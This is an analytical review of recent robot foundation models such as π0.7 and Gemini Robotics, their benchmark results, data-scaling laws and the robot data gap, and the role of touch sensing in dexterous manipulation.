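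π0.7, which the company published in April 2026, was an attempt to do without fine-tuning. Much of the change was in the labels. Recordings differ in quality, and a network that copies all of them learns an average of good and bad technique. The π0.7 team therefore labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. In use, the software asks for quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. That let the team train on failures and on the output of its earlier models, including attempts by the specialists that had practised with reinforcement learning.

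Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels mattered by training eight laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings and on all of them, each with and without labels. Performance kept improving as the data grew when the models had labels, but adding the poorer recordings could make the robot worse when they didn't.

π0.7 can also receive a picture of the near future. A second network, which began as an image generator, takes the current camera view and an instruction such as "open the fridge door" and produces images of the scene with the door open. The policy then works out which movements would lead there. This brings in more knowledge from the web, since the image generator has learned from far more pictures than any robot has taken.

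The tests covered several kinds of novelty:

- On familiar but difficult jobs, such as espresso, laundry and box building, the single model roughly matched the π\*0.6 specialists. On laundry and boxes it completed more per hour.
- In four kitchens and two bedrooms missing from the training data, it faced 14 sequences of three to six instructions and followed far more of them than π0.5 and π0.6 did.
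- On short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker, it often succeeded although the team had not collected data for them.
- On a pair of heavy industrial arms with no laundry recordings, it folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, using a different grip from the one operators had used on smaller arms.

Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), described the robot as matching experts at folding shirts. The experts were ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had averaged 375 hours of steering robots. Each tried the task three times on the same industrial arms without practice, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. No whole number of successes in 30 trials gives 80.6%, so one of the two figures must be slightly off. With 30 trials, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and Ai and colleagues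 do not state how many attempts the robot made. The operators would also have improved with practice, and they were steering clumsy arms remotely, whereas a person folding a shirt by hand would rarely fail.

All the comparisons were with the company's own earlier models or operators. Some scores measure progress rather than success. In the peanut butter sandwich test, a robot earns points for removing the lid, spreading and cutting, even if it never finishes. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data, and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

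### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It was the company's first model to control a humanoid's whole body; earlier ones had moved only the upper half. Google DeepMind (2026) said it could adapt to an entirely new robot with a few hours of data. More than 100 outside testers have access to it, according to TNW's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

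The company's own charts show very uneven results. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the figures for the humanoid Apollo, and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* adds one for a pair of ordinary arms:

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo, whole body | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
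| Apollo, whole body | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hand | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hand | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hand | Close or open a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hand | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo, five-fingered hand | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms, two-finger gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

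The five hand results are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts at each task. If so, chance could explain the difference between 36% and 40%, but the gap between screwing a bulb in and unscrewing it is far too large to be luck. DeepMind acknowledges in the caption that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". The simple gripper did better than the hand on most of the delicate work, but the two were tested on different tasks.

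Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out in November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 10% to 20%. The model also sorted car parts in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, but a factory job of that kind is weak evidence that the model can handle a wide range of tasks.

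These tasks are more varied than RT-2's, which mostly involved picking up objects, moving them and opening or closing drawers. The results would better support the claim of generality if DeepMind separated the tasks that resembled the training data from those that did not, as Ai and colleagues tried to do.

### What happens when the scene or the wording changes

Some outside tests deliberately change the conditions. LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, had become a standard benchmark for VLAs, and models fine-tuned on its demonstrations commonly scored above 90%. LIBERO-PRO keeps the simulated world but swaps the positions of objects or changes the task given in the instruction. A policy that has memorised where the bowl usually stands will reach for the wrong place.

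*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, reports that a fine-tuned π0.5 scored 34.9% on a version of LIBERO-PRO with 3,000 episodes, 50 for each combination of task and change. The study also found that the scoring program applies some unwritten rules, such as how far a drawer must open. π0.5 should have had an advantage here because it had trained on demonstrations that satisfied those rules, so its low score looks like a real failure to cope with the changes.

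RoboLab-120 contains 120 simulated tasks that test whether a robot can recognise objects, understand how they relate to one another and follow a procedure. Each task comes with a default, a vague and a specific instruction. If the default names the banana and the bowl, for instance, the vague version might only ask the robot to put the fruit away. The scene and the required movements stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the wording.

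With vague instructions, π0.5's success rate dropped by almost half, from 28.0% to 15.2%. FLUX 3 Action's dropped by about a third, from 42.9% to 28.4%. FLUX 3 Action belongs to a related family, world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The best VLA on the benchmark's public leaderboard scored 49.2% with default instructions.

Those figures slightly understate how well the policies perform. Bagherieh and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 120 tasks, where either an object was too big or heavy for a normal two-finger grip or the marking program rejected an acceptable result. If the best VLA failed every attempt at those 25, its success rate on the other tasks would be about 62%. But the faults can't explain the drop between wordings.

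Simulated images also differ from real ones, which could handicap a policy trained mostly on real recordings. The Apple team therefore ran 12 tasks on a physical arm, with nine attempts at each. The cameras were arranged much as in DROID, a large public collection of demonstrations. Some of the results were:

| Instruction | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
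| Put the Rubik's Cube to the left of the bowl | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Pack canned foods into the bin | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Put all the lemons and the orange on the plate | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All 12 tasks | 30 of 108 | 49 of 108 |

The tasks in the first and fifth rows both involve picking up small things and putting them on or in a dish, but the results are opposite. Both policies often grasped the wrong object, including ones the instruction excluded, such as the hammer. Bagherieh and colleagues were promoting a rival approach, in which a general-purpose AI model commands the arm, and it did far better on the same tasks. They also ended a specialist policy's trial if the arm's controller stopped on an error, while their own system could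 clear the error and carry on. The specialists may have succeeded less often as a result, but that doesn't explain why a policy picked up the hammer.

The demonstrations are part of the explanation. Ai and colleagues note that if robots always do the same thing in a given scene, a network trained on the recordings will often ignore the instruction and repeat the usual behaviour. The training data for π0.7 contained many recordings of clearing tables, with rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub. To test whether the model would follow a different instruction, the researchers asked it to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. The older models struggled, and π0.7 did much better. For another reversed task, moving food from the microwave back to the fridge, π0.7 needed the generated pictures to succeed.

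Fan and colleagues attribute some of the brittleness to the networks' design. Most VLAs process the image with a separate vision network and pass only its final output to the rest of the system. By testing which layers mattered, the researchers found that the information most useful for movement, such as edges and fine geometry, is often strongest well before the final layers. Their model has no separate vision network, and the part that controls movement also uses the early layers. The model held up particularly well when the camera moved or the image was noisy. If they are right, better architecture could remove some of the failures without new demonstrations.

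### New skills or familiar pieces

Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 shows the "first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that it combines skills from different tasks to do a new one. The company compares this to a language model that has learned to translate into French and to write in a data format called JSON, and so can produce a French translation in JSON without having seen an example. This ability would be important for robots because people can't demonstrate every household chore, but they may be able to demonstrate the basic skills that chores require.

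In the company's best-documented example, a robot was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and finished just part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). The team then trained a second network on the instructions people had given. With that network supplying the steps, the robot worked alone about as well as it had with live coaching.

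Teaching a robot a chore by talking to it is an advance over recording hundreds of demonstrations. But it is weaker evidence of recombination than the shirt-folding result, because a person supplied the plan and the robot carried out one short, fairly ordinary step at a time. The shirt-folding robot had to find movements that suited different arms.

It is also hard to show that any task was new. The team searched its data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with related material in DROID. Ai and colleagues admit that with so large a collection they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a user who can simply ask for a chore doesn't care whether the robot invented the solution or assembled it from parts. That is fair when the chore works, but predicting whether the next one will work requires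 knowing how similar the nearest recording must be, which nobody yet knows.

One of their experiments does favour the optimists. They retrained the model twice, once without the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks and once without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short unseen tasks. So π0.7 was drawing on experience of other tasks, which recombination requires.

The critics have firmer numbers for their claim that these policies fail outside their training data, but mostly for an older model. π0.5 was well over a year old when the Apple team tested it, and π0.7 improved most on following unusual instructions, which is where π0.5 had failed. FLUX 3 Action did better than π0.5 in the same trials but still failed in more than half of them. A success rate of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks is also far from total failure, though at 70% a robot given three new chores in a row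 would complete all of them only about a third of the time.

The way Physical Intelligence sells its models also indicates how general they are. In October 2026 it opened them to outside companies, which use them in machines ranging from wheel loaders to food-preparation robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers upload demonstrations of their own task, fine-tune a model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. The robot maker Almond needed four days of this before its robot could smooth the edges of a metal part. Starting from scratch would probably have taken far longer, but customers still have to record demonstrations of each job and correct the robot's mistakes on it. A household can't do this for every chore, though a business can do it for one repeated task.

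## How much robot data is needed, and whether more of it is enough

Optimists expect Physical Intelligence's customers to need fewer demonstrations of their own as labs train on more data. They base this on language models, which stopped needing separate training for most tasks once they were trained on enough text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on different amounts of text and measured the loss, a number that is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The loss followed a power law, which Sartor and Thompson write as

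$$L(D) = \left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ determines how quickly more data helps. For text, $\alpha$ was about 0.076, so doubling the data cut the loss by only about 5%, but the improvement was very regular. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss also followed power laws in model size and computing power. A lab could therefore train a few small models and extend the trend to estimate how well a far larger one would perform before paying for it. If robots' failure rates fall in the same way, a lab with enough money could build a general-purpose robot just by paying for more data and computing power.

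The formula fits robot data less well than it fits text. It counts every unit of data equally, but a thousand recordings of one arm clearing one table are nearly identical. *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes a robot model whose loss closely matched a version of the formula that discounts repeated data. Each robot recording also takes up an operator's time and usually a robot's, whereas web text costs almost nothing per page. Even a low loss does not guarantee that a robot will perform well. In robomimic, a study of imitation learning, the saved version of a policy with the lowest loss did significantly worse than the version that did best in trials.

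### Amount against variety

Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers and fitted a separate curve to each experiment that measured success with at least three amounts of data. They used the failure rate in place of the loss and allowed for a floor below which the failure rate cannot fall. The median exponent for data was 0.217. With that exponent, and ignoring the floor, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data.

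The exponent averaged 0.389 when robots faced familiar conditions, which means that about six times the data would halve the failures. In unfamiliar conditions it averaged 0.155, and halving the failures would take nearly 90 times the data. A general-purpose robot spends most of its time in unfamiliar conditions, so the second exponent matters more for the claim of generality.

Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. That comparison is shaky, because the language exponents measure how loss falls and the robot exponents measure how the rate of failed tasks falls. Their averages leave out the 13% of fits with exponents outside the expected range, including any in which more data made the robot worse. The typical experiment also covered only a tenfold range of data. The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%, and at the mean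 exponent of 0.276, raising that to 99% would take roughly 300,000 times as much data. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows why collecting more of the same data is an unattractive plan.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied the amount of training data separately from its variety. They collected demonstrations without a robot by recording people using UMI, a hand-held gripper with a camera. The two tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and then setting the bottle on a coaster, and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they collected demonstrations in up to 32 places and with up to 64 objects, trained policies on various subsets, and tested each policy in places or with objects missing from its training data. They ran more than 15,000 robot trials in total.

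The gap between the score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. More demonstrations in the same place stopped helping after about 50. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a collection of first-person video of skilled work, gives the pouring scores as 0.14 out of 1 with one training place and 0.74 with sixteen. With sixteen places, using four bottles in each instead of one made no difference.

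Lin and colleagues then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, which took four people one afternoon. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts across all four tasks, in places and with objects absent from the training data. This is some of the best evidence for the generality claim, though only for new places and objects, not new tasks. The policies used a vision network already trained on a very large number of images. When the researchers trained it from scratch instead, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

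Even here, the last few percent seem to require far more data. Lin and colleagues predict from their fitted curve that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times as many as they used.

Variety doesn't always matter more than quantity. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trained in simulation, found that picking improved steadily as demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000, while adding more simulated environments had little effect. The paper suggests that varied shapes and movements may matter more than varied backgrounds. Each environment also contained several rooms, so even the least varied training set may have had plenty of backgrounds.

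Models that learn many tasks improve with more data, but slowly. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that a model called GO-1 scored 0.28 on average without pretraining, 0.47 after pretraining on 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 after pretraining on a million. The demonstrations came from AgiBot World, a collection covering 217 everyday tasks. The tenfold increase from 100,000 to a million cut the gap to a perfect score of 1 by about a fifth. If that rate held, halving the remaining gap would take about a thousand times more data.

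The start-up Generalist AI has reported a power law over a far larger collection, more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation. Models with about a billion adjustable values stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. But Generalist measured how well the models predicted recorded actions, which robomimic showed is an unreliable guide to how often a robot finishes its task. The Toyota Research Institute measured success in trials where testers did not know which policy was running. A pretrained model matched policies trained on one task while using a third to a fifth as much data for that task. Without the task-specific data, its results were mixed.

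Tight tolerances change the numbers again. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm put a peg into a hole and varied the gap around the peg. Their fitted exponents imply that halving the failures takes about 2.6 times the data with a gap of 10 millimetres, and 38 times with a gap of 4. They found that the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate follows

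$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where $P$ is the gap, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants and $c$ is a limit for the whole system. As the gap shrinks towards $c$, about 2.4 millimetres here, the data needed grows without bound. A camera on the wrist, or better demonstrations, lowered the limit. For precise work, then, a lab may gain more from a better sensor than from another year of recording.

### The 100,000-year gap

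The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg of the Dex-Net team. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), a version of an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings Goldberg knew of amounted to about one year. At that pace, collecting a ChatGPT-sized set of robot data would take 100,000 years.

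Goldberg assumes that robots need as much data as language models, that hours are the right unit for measuring it, that only teleoperation data counts, and that data collection won't speed up. The last assumption failed the same year, when Generalist reported 270,000 hours of data. That is about 31 years of continuous recording, which would cut the gap from 100,000-fold to about 3,200-fold.

Jeannette Bohg of Stanford University said at a 2024 ICRA panel that robot data would have to grow by a factor of 27 million to match what language researchers have. This is reported in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* editorial, reprinted by Mobility Engineering Technology as *Will Generative AI Transform Robotics?*. The editorial adds that Bohg saw no fundamental obstacle to closing the gap, but does not explain how Bohg arrived at the figure.

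Estimates that text data exceeds robot data by a factor of millions depend heavily on what is counted. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), a blog post, gets a factor of 10 million by dividing 10 trillion tokens of text, which are fragments of words, by a million whole robot recordings. If each recording lasts 30 seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the recordings contain 300 million pictures, and dividing the tokens by pictures instead gives a factor of about 33,000.

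The roboticist Chris Paxton made a fuller estimate in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. His target is 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's language model Llama 2. He assumes that a robot records ten pictures a second, that each holds only one token's worth of useful information because robot footage is so repetitive, and that the robot collects useful data about a tenth of the time. One robot would then need 70,000 years, rounded up. With 1,000 robots, plus ten hours of simulation and ten hours of human video for every robot-hour, his estimate falls to 0.7 years.

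The final step contains a mistake, or at least a very generous assumption. Paxton divides by ten for simulation and by ten again for video, as if each robot-hour came with 99 others. But one hour of robot data plus ten of simulation plus ten of video makes 21 hours. Here is the same calculation with that and other assumptions changed:

| Assumptions | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| One robot | 70,000 years |
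| 1,000 robots | 70 years |
| 1,000 robots, simulation and video multiplied together (Paxton) | 0.7 years |
| 1,000 robots, simulation and video added | 3.3 years |
| The same, but an hour of simulation or video is worth a tenth of a robot-hour | 23 years |
| 1,000 robots alone, with 100 useful tokens per picture | 0.7 years |
| 100,000 robots alone | 0.7 years |

Estimates of how long 1,000 robots would take to collect enough data range from eight months to 70 years. The estimate depends most on how much a robot learns from each new picture, and nobody has measured that. Paxton estimated that such a fleet would cost about a billion dollars for a year. A fleet of 100,000 is some way off, since makers shipped only about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025.

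These estimates all start from language models, and starting from robot tasks instead gives a very different figure. Lin and colleagues predicted 1,191 combinations for one task, which comes to about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 each. UMI's developers once collected 1,400 demonstrations across 30 locations in 12 hours of work, or about 31 seconds each. At that speed, a thousand such tasks would take roughly 510,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. Generalist already has more than half that many hours of data.

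The estimate is surely too low, because moving a computer mouse is easier than most chores, the figure of 1,191 comes from extending a curve far beyond the data, and people will want robots to do more than a thousand chores. But a vision-language-action model starts with what it learned from the web, so it may not need enough robot data to match all 100,000 years. The plausible range for the gap therefore covers several orders of magnitude, and a large company could afford to collect the amount of data at the lower end.

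### The argument among roboticists

Roboticists have argued about scaling at their main conferences every year since ChatGPT came out. The central question at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning was whether training a large neural network on a very large dataset is a feasible way to solve robotics. Nishanth Kumar, who attended, collected the arguments from talks and conversations in an essay and tried to present each side impartially. OODA Loop's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* excerpts the essay.

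The 2024 ICRA panel debated whether generative AI would make many traditional methods obsolete. Chad Jenkins of the University of Michigan objected that people have to be able to trust a robot to work when they need it, and thought robotics would always fall back on models based on physical understanding.

The following May, ICRA closed with the debate in Atlanta, in which six researchers argued assigned sides. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for data, while Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for models. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the event.

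Tedrake had the best argument for data because he based it on work with a real robot. His team had trained a two-armed machine to core and slice apples, which differ in size and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own errors, a behavior engineers had previously programmed by hand. Rus added that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry from first principles, so for such tasks there is no physics model to use instead of data. MIT's account gives no success rate for the apple task, which makes it hard to judge how dependable the recovery was.

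Kaelbling warned that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Park similarly warned that a system that handles more than 99% of cases can still cause a catastrophe in the rare remaining ones, and Grassmann gave self-driving cars as an example. The power laws support this worry, since each further cut in failures requires more data than the last. But they don't show whether engineers could build a model that covers those rare cases.

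Billard argued that a student needs good examples more than additional ones, and that a new recording is valuable only for the information it adds. Lin and colleagues' results fit this argument, as do those of CUPID, a method that estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the finished policy. On simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected with CUPID, matched the best published results.

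Goldberg, who moderated, holds a middle position. He accepts the computer scientist Rich Sutton's lesson from the history of AI that general methods fed with data eventually beat hand-built knowledge, and he expects such methods to produce general-purpose robots one day. Until then, he wants companies to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning planners, controllers and filters that people can test one at a time. Robots built this way can earn money now, and their work supplies data for learning the next skill.

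Goldberg's examples are the robot taxis of Waymo and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. The company has since moved from sorting packages to stacking them, which is useful progress but still far from working in a kitchen.

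### Other places to get data

Simulation can produce robot data much faster than human demonstration. Nvidia's researchers generated 780,000 simulated recordings for their GR00T N1 model in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. *Physical AI* collects several measurements of how useful such data is. On four tasks where the simulation closely matched the real set-up, fewer than 1,600 simulated recordings were as useful as 200 real ones. Another team found that adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%, even when the team already had 400 real demonstrations.

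In a study of a robot pushing objects, adding simulated data raised the success rate two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew. Accurate physics helped more than realistic images. Goldberg doubts that simulation can go much further for manipulation, because tiny errors in friction or shape determine whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. Simulation does work to some extent, since the *MolmoB0T* policies learned in simulation and then ran on real robots without further training.

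Video of people is plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, roughly a third of the 100,000 years even if all of it were usable. Most of it does not show anyone handling objects, and two-dimensional video does not reveal exactly how the fingers moved or how hard they pressed.

Recordings of people made specifically to train robots are more useful. In the EgoMimic experiments, an hour of wearing camera glasses produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation, and an extra hour of human data improved the policy more than an extra hour of robot data did. The researchers had built the robot to resemble a person and recorded both with the same sensors, so other robots would probably gain less. According to *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, a page by the investment firm Wing VC, the start-up Sunday Robotics sends people gloves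 shaped like its robot's hands and says it trained a model on about 10 million household episodes without any robot data. The page gives no test results for this claim.

Kyle Vedder of Physical Intelligence gives a larger-scale example in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, writing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks because it was pretrained on first-person human video and recordings of teleoperated robots.

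Labs can also pool data from different robots. Open X-Embodiment combines over a million recordings from 60 datasets, 34 laboratories and 22 kinds of robot. Data from different robots clearly helps with walking. Researchers who trained policies on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies found that adding new bodies helped much more than adding data on the old ones, and their best policy ran on two real Unitree robots, one with four legs and one with two. Results for manipulation are mixed. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training π0.5 came from mobile robots working in homes, yet the model still coped with homes it had not seen. But when another team trained one policy on several kinds of robot hand, it turned a cube less well than a policy trained for a single hand.

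Both Goldberg and Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence are counting on robots at work to supply the data. Levine expects a "self-improvement flywheel" in which robots improve by working and so get more work. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, his median estimate for when robots will run households on their own is 2030.

There is evidence that robots learn a single job faster when more of them collect data. In experiments with SOP, a 2026 method that sends several robots' experience to one learner, the time to reach an 80% success rate fell from 174 minutes with one robot to 72 with four.

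Paxton doubts this leads to generality. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, he argues that customers want a success rate of 97% to 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach it is to narrow the job until nothing unexpected happens. The robot then records the same thing all day. Failures are the most useful recordings, but they become rarer as the robot improves. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts a day fails 20 times a day at 98% and once at 99.9%. Paxton cites a Xiaomi nut-inserting robot that took about four months to go from 90.2% to 98%.

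Physical Intelligence's wheel loaders and food-preparation robots fit Paxton's description fairly well, since each does one repeated job. He makes an exception for homes, where new situations come up constantly and a remote operator can take over. If he is right, a company like 1X, whose home robot depends on operators for most tasks, may be collecting better data than a company whose factory robots need no help. That advantage would last only as long as customers put up with a robot that needs so much help.

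### Whether a robot can be pretrained

Some critics, including Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, think the idea that robots mainly need more data is flawed. *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, the text of a May 2026 talk in Edmonton, argues a related position. The speaker accepts that pretraining helps and that average scores rise with data, but says that language models became general when they performed well on tasks unlike their training, and that nobody has shown robots doing this at any scale.

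According to the talk, small physical changes create new control problems. A drawer with a different handle, a softer gripper or a person walking through the room can each take a robot outside its training data, and robots normally work in such conditions. The world is much bigger than any model of it, so no fixed dataset could cover it. The speaker argues that further training for each customer does not solve the problem, because every new site needs its own engineers, and that the robot must therefore keep learning after it leaves the lab. The speaker also says researchers should plot ability against useful experience, where one failure followed by a correction could count for more than ten thousand easy successes.

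*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that the existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment, variety in the training data, or extra computing during one attempt. None covers a robot that turns each job into a lasting skill before moving on to the next. The gap is real, but the talk offers no experiment in which such experience produces general ability. Its approach also faces the same difficulty as Goldberg's flywheel, which is getting robots into enough unfamiliar situations to learn from.

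Vedder still expects robots to follow language models, though by a longer route. He calls the field "science rich and data poor" and thinks imitating people will not produce a reliable general model, however many demonstrations labs collect, because nobody can correct a robot by hand on every new task. Language models got past imitation through reinforcement learning on problems a computer could check. Vedder wants robots to do the same in conventional simulators, using scenes that researchers reconstruct from real ones, and then return to the physical world. This would reduce the need for demonstrations, but it requires a simulator that models contact accurately, which was the main difficulty with OpenAI's robot hand.

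## Touch, hands and contact forces

Vedder's plan depends on simulators that model contact accurately. Brooks makes the more basic complaint that most of the data that companies collect for robots contains no record of contact. In his September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoids trained this way will not become dexterous, however much companies spend.

### Brooks's argument

The essay begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the three great successes of end-to-end learning. Brooks argues that in each case engineers first put the signal into a well-chosen form, whereas the usual account is that they stopped imposing their own ideas and let networks learn everything. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using what telephone engineers had learned about which parts of a voice a listener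 needs. Image networks receive pixels arranged in a grid, and their first layers detect the same patterns everywhere in the picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text split into tokens.

Those forms existed because people had long recorded sound, pictures and writing for others to take in elsewhere or later. Nobody has a comparable way to store, send and play back touch.

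Human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect steady pressure, and others detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's lab at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long.

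Brooks concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had said they would train their humanoids on video of people at work, which shows how hands move but not how hard they press. Operators who steer robots remotely get at most a crude sense of force. He also thinks the networks are learning the wrong thing, since they map current sensor readings to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

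The historical step is the weakest part of this argument. Image networks have needed less built-in structure as their training sets have grown. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, cut a picture into square patches and learn most of the rest. Language models also fit Brooks's argument poorly, since he acknowledges that everyone had expected them to need some experience of the physical world. A reader commented under the essay that sceptics once called text the wrong data for learning language, but the models learned it anyway.

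The match video is not conclusive either. A roboticist commenting as Oliver noted that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet took only about 20 seconds to find a method that didn't need it. He expected practice to close most of the gap. He also said that his group's robot hands could handle objects robustly without any sensing, because soft material adapts to an object's shape. He still agreed with Brooks about humanoids.

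Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that people without touch can't reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking, and that humanoid makers promise robots that can do every manual job. His reply is a good answer to the makers' broadest promises, but it also narrows his claim, because a robot that could see what it was doing could do many household chores without touch.

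### When a plug meets a socket

Vision alone isn't enough to put a plug into a socket. A camera can guide the gripper to the socket, but then the plug and the fingers hide the pins. The image looks almost the same whether the pins are entering the holes or pressing on the plastic beside them.

The forces differ. Suppose that the two pins sit 6 millimetres either side of the plug's centre, and the robot pushes with 10 newtons. If the plug is level but has missed the holes, both pins press on the socket and their twisting effects cancel. If the plug is tilted, one pin touches first, and the push produces a torque about the plug's centre of

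$$\tau = F d = 10 \times 0.006 = 0.06 \text{ newton-metres}$$

The direction of the torque shows which way to straighten the plug. Once it is straight, the robot can slide it across the socket until the resistance drops, which means the pins have lined up with the holes. After that, a rising force is normal as long as the plug keeps moving, but if it stops, it has jammed.

Touch also helps during a grasp. A sensor that measures both the squeeze and the sideways load can detect when the load is close to the most that friction can hold, so the robot can squeeze harder before the mug slips.

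Robots now measure contact in four main ways:

- A force-torque sensor at the wrist or fingertip gives six numbers, three forces and three torques, for everything the hand is touching.
- A tactile array divides a fingertip into separate sensing points. One commercial sensor has 16, each measuring force in three directions.
- A gel sensor, such as GelSight, has a small camera behind a soft pad and photographs how the pad deforms.
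- The current in the arm's motors rises when something resists the arm, so it reveals some contact without any extra sensor.

Honda has built a hand with a force sensor in each fingertip and 288 tactile channels across the fingers and palm, about one for every 60 receptors in a human hand. But the number of channels is a poor guide to ability, because the camera in a gel sensor records thousands of pixels and the sensor still can't detect a load as well as a person can.

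Sensors and fingers also have to be durable. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most robots still have a type of two-finger gripper that dates from the 1960s. Honda's hand has completed more than 450,000 test cycles. At a warehouse worker's pace of 400 picks an hour, that would be about 1,100 hours of work, which is encouraging but less than a year of single shifts.

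Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticised for relying on video, launched a humanoid with touch sensors on 9 October 2025, according to Robophilosophy's *Launch of Figure 03*. Figure says it developed its own fingertip sensor because existing ones could not withstand real-world use, and that its sensor can detect a pressure of three grams. The robot also has cameras in its palms. The new hand addresses Brooks's complaint about hardware, but the videos Figure collects of people still contain no touch readings.

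### Policies with and without touch

The clearest evidence that touch helps comes from insertion tasks. In *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to insert a key, a two-pin plug, a three-pin plug, a USB connector and an Ethernet connector. Each policy learned from the same demonstrations, about 160 per task, and had 30 attempts at each task on a physical robot. Three policies that used only cameras and joint positions had average success rates of 10.0%, 15.3% and 18.7%. Two that added touch readings to the network's other inputs averaged 39.3% and 46.0%. PACE, which used the same touch readings differently, averaged 90.7%.

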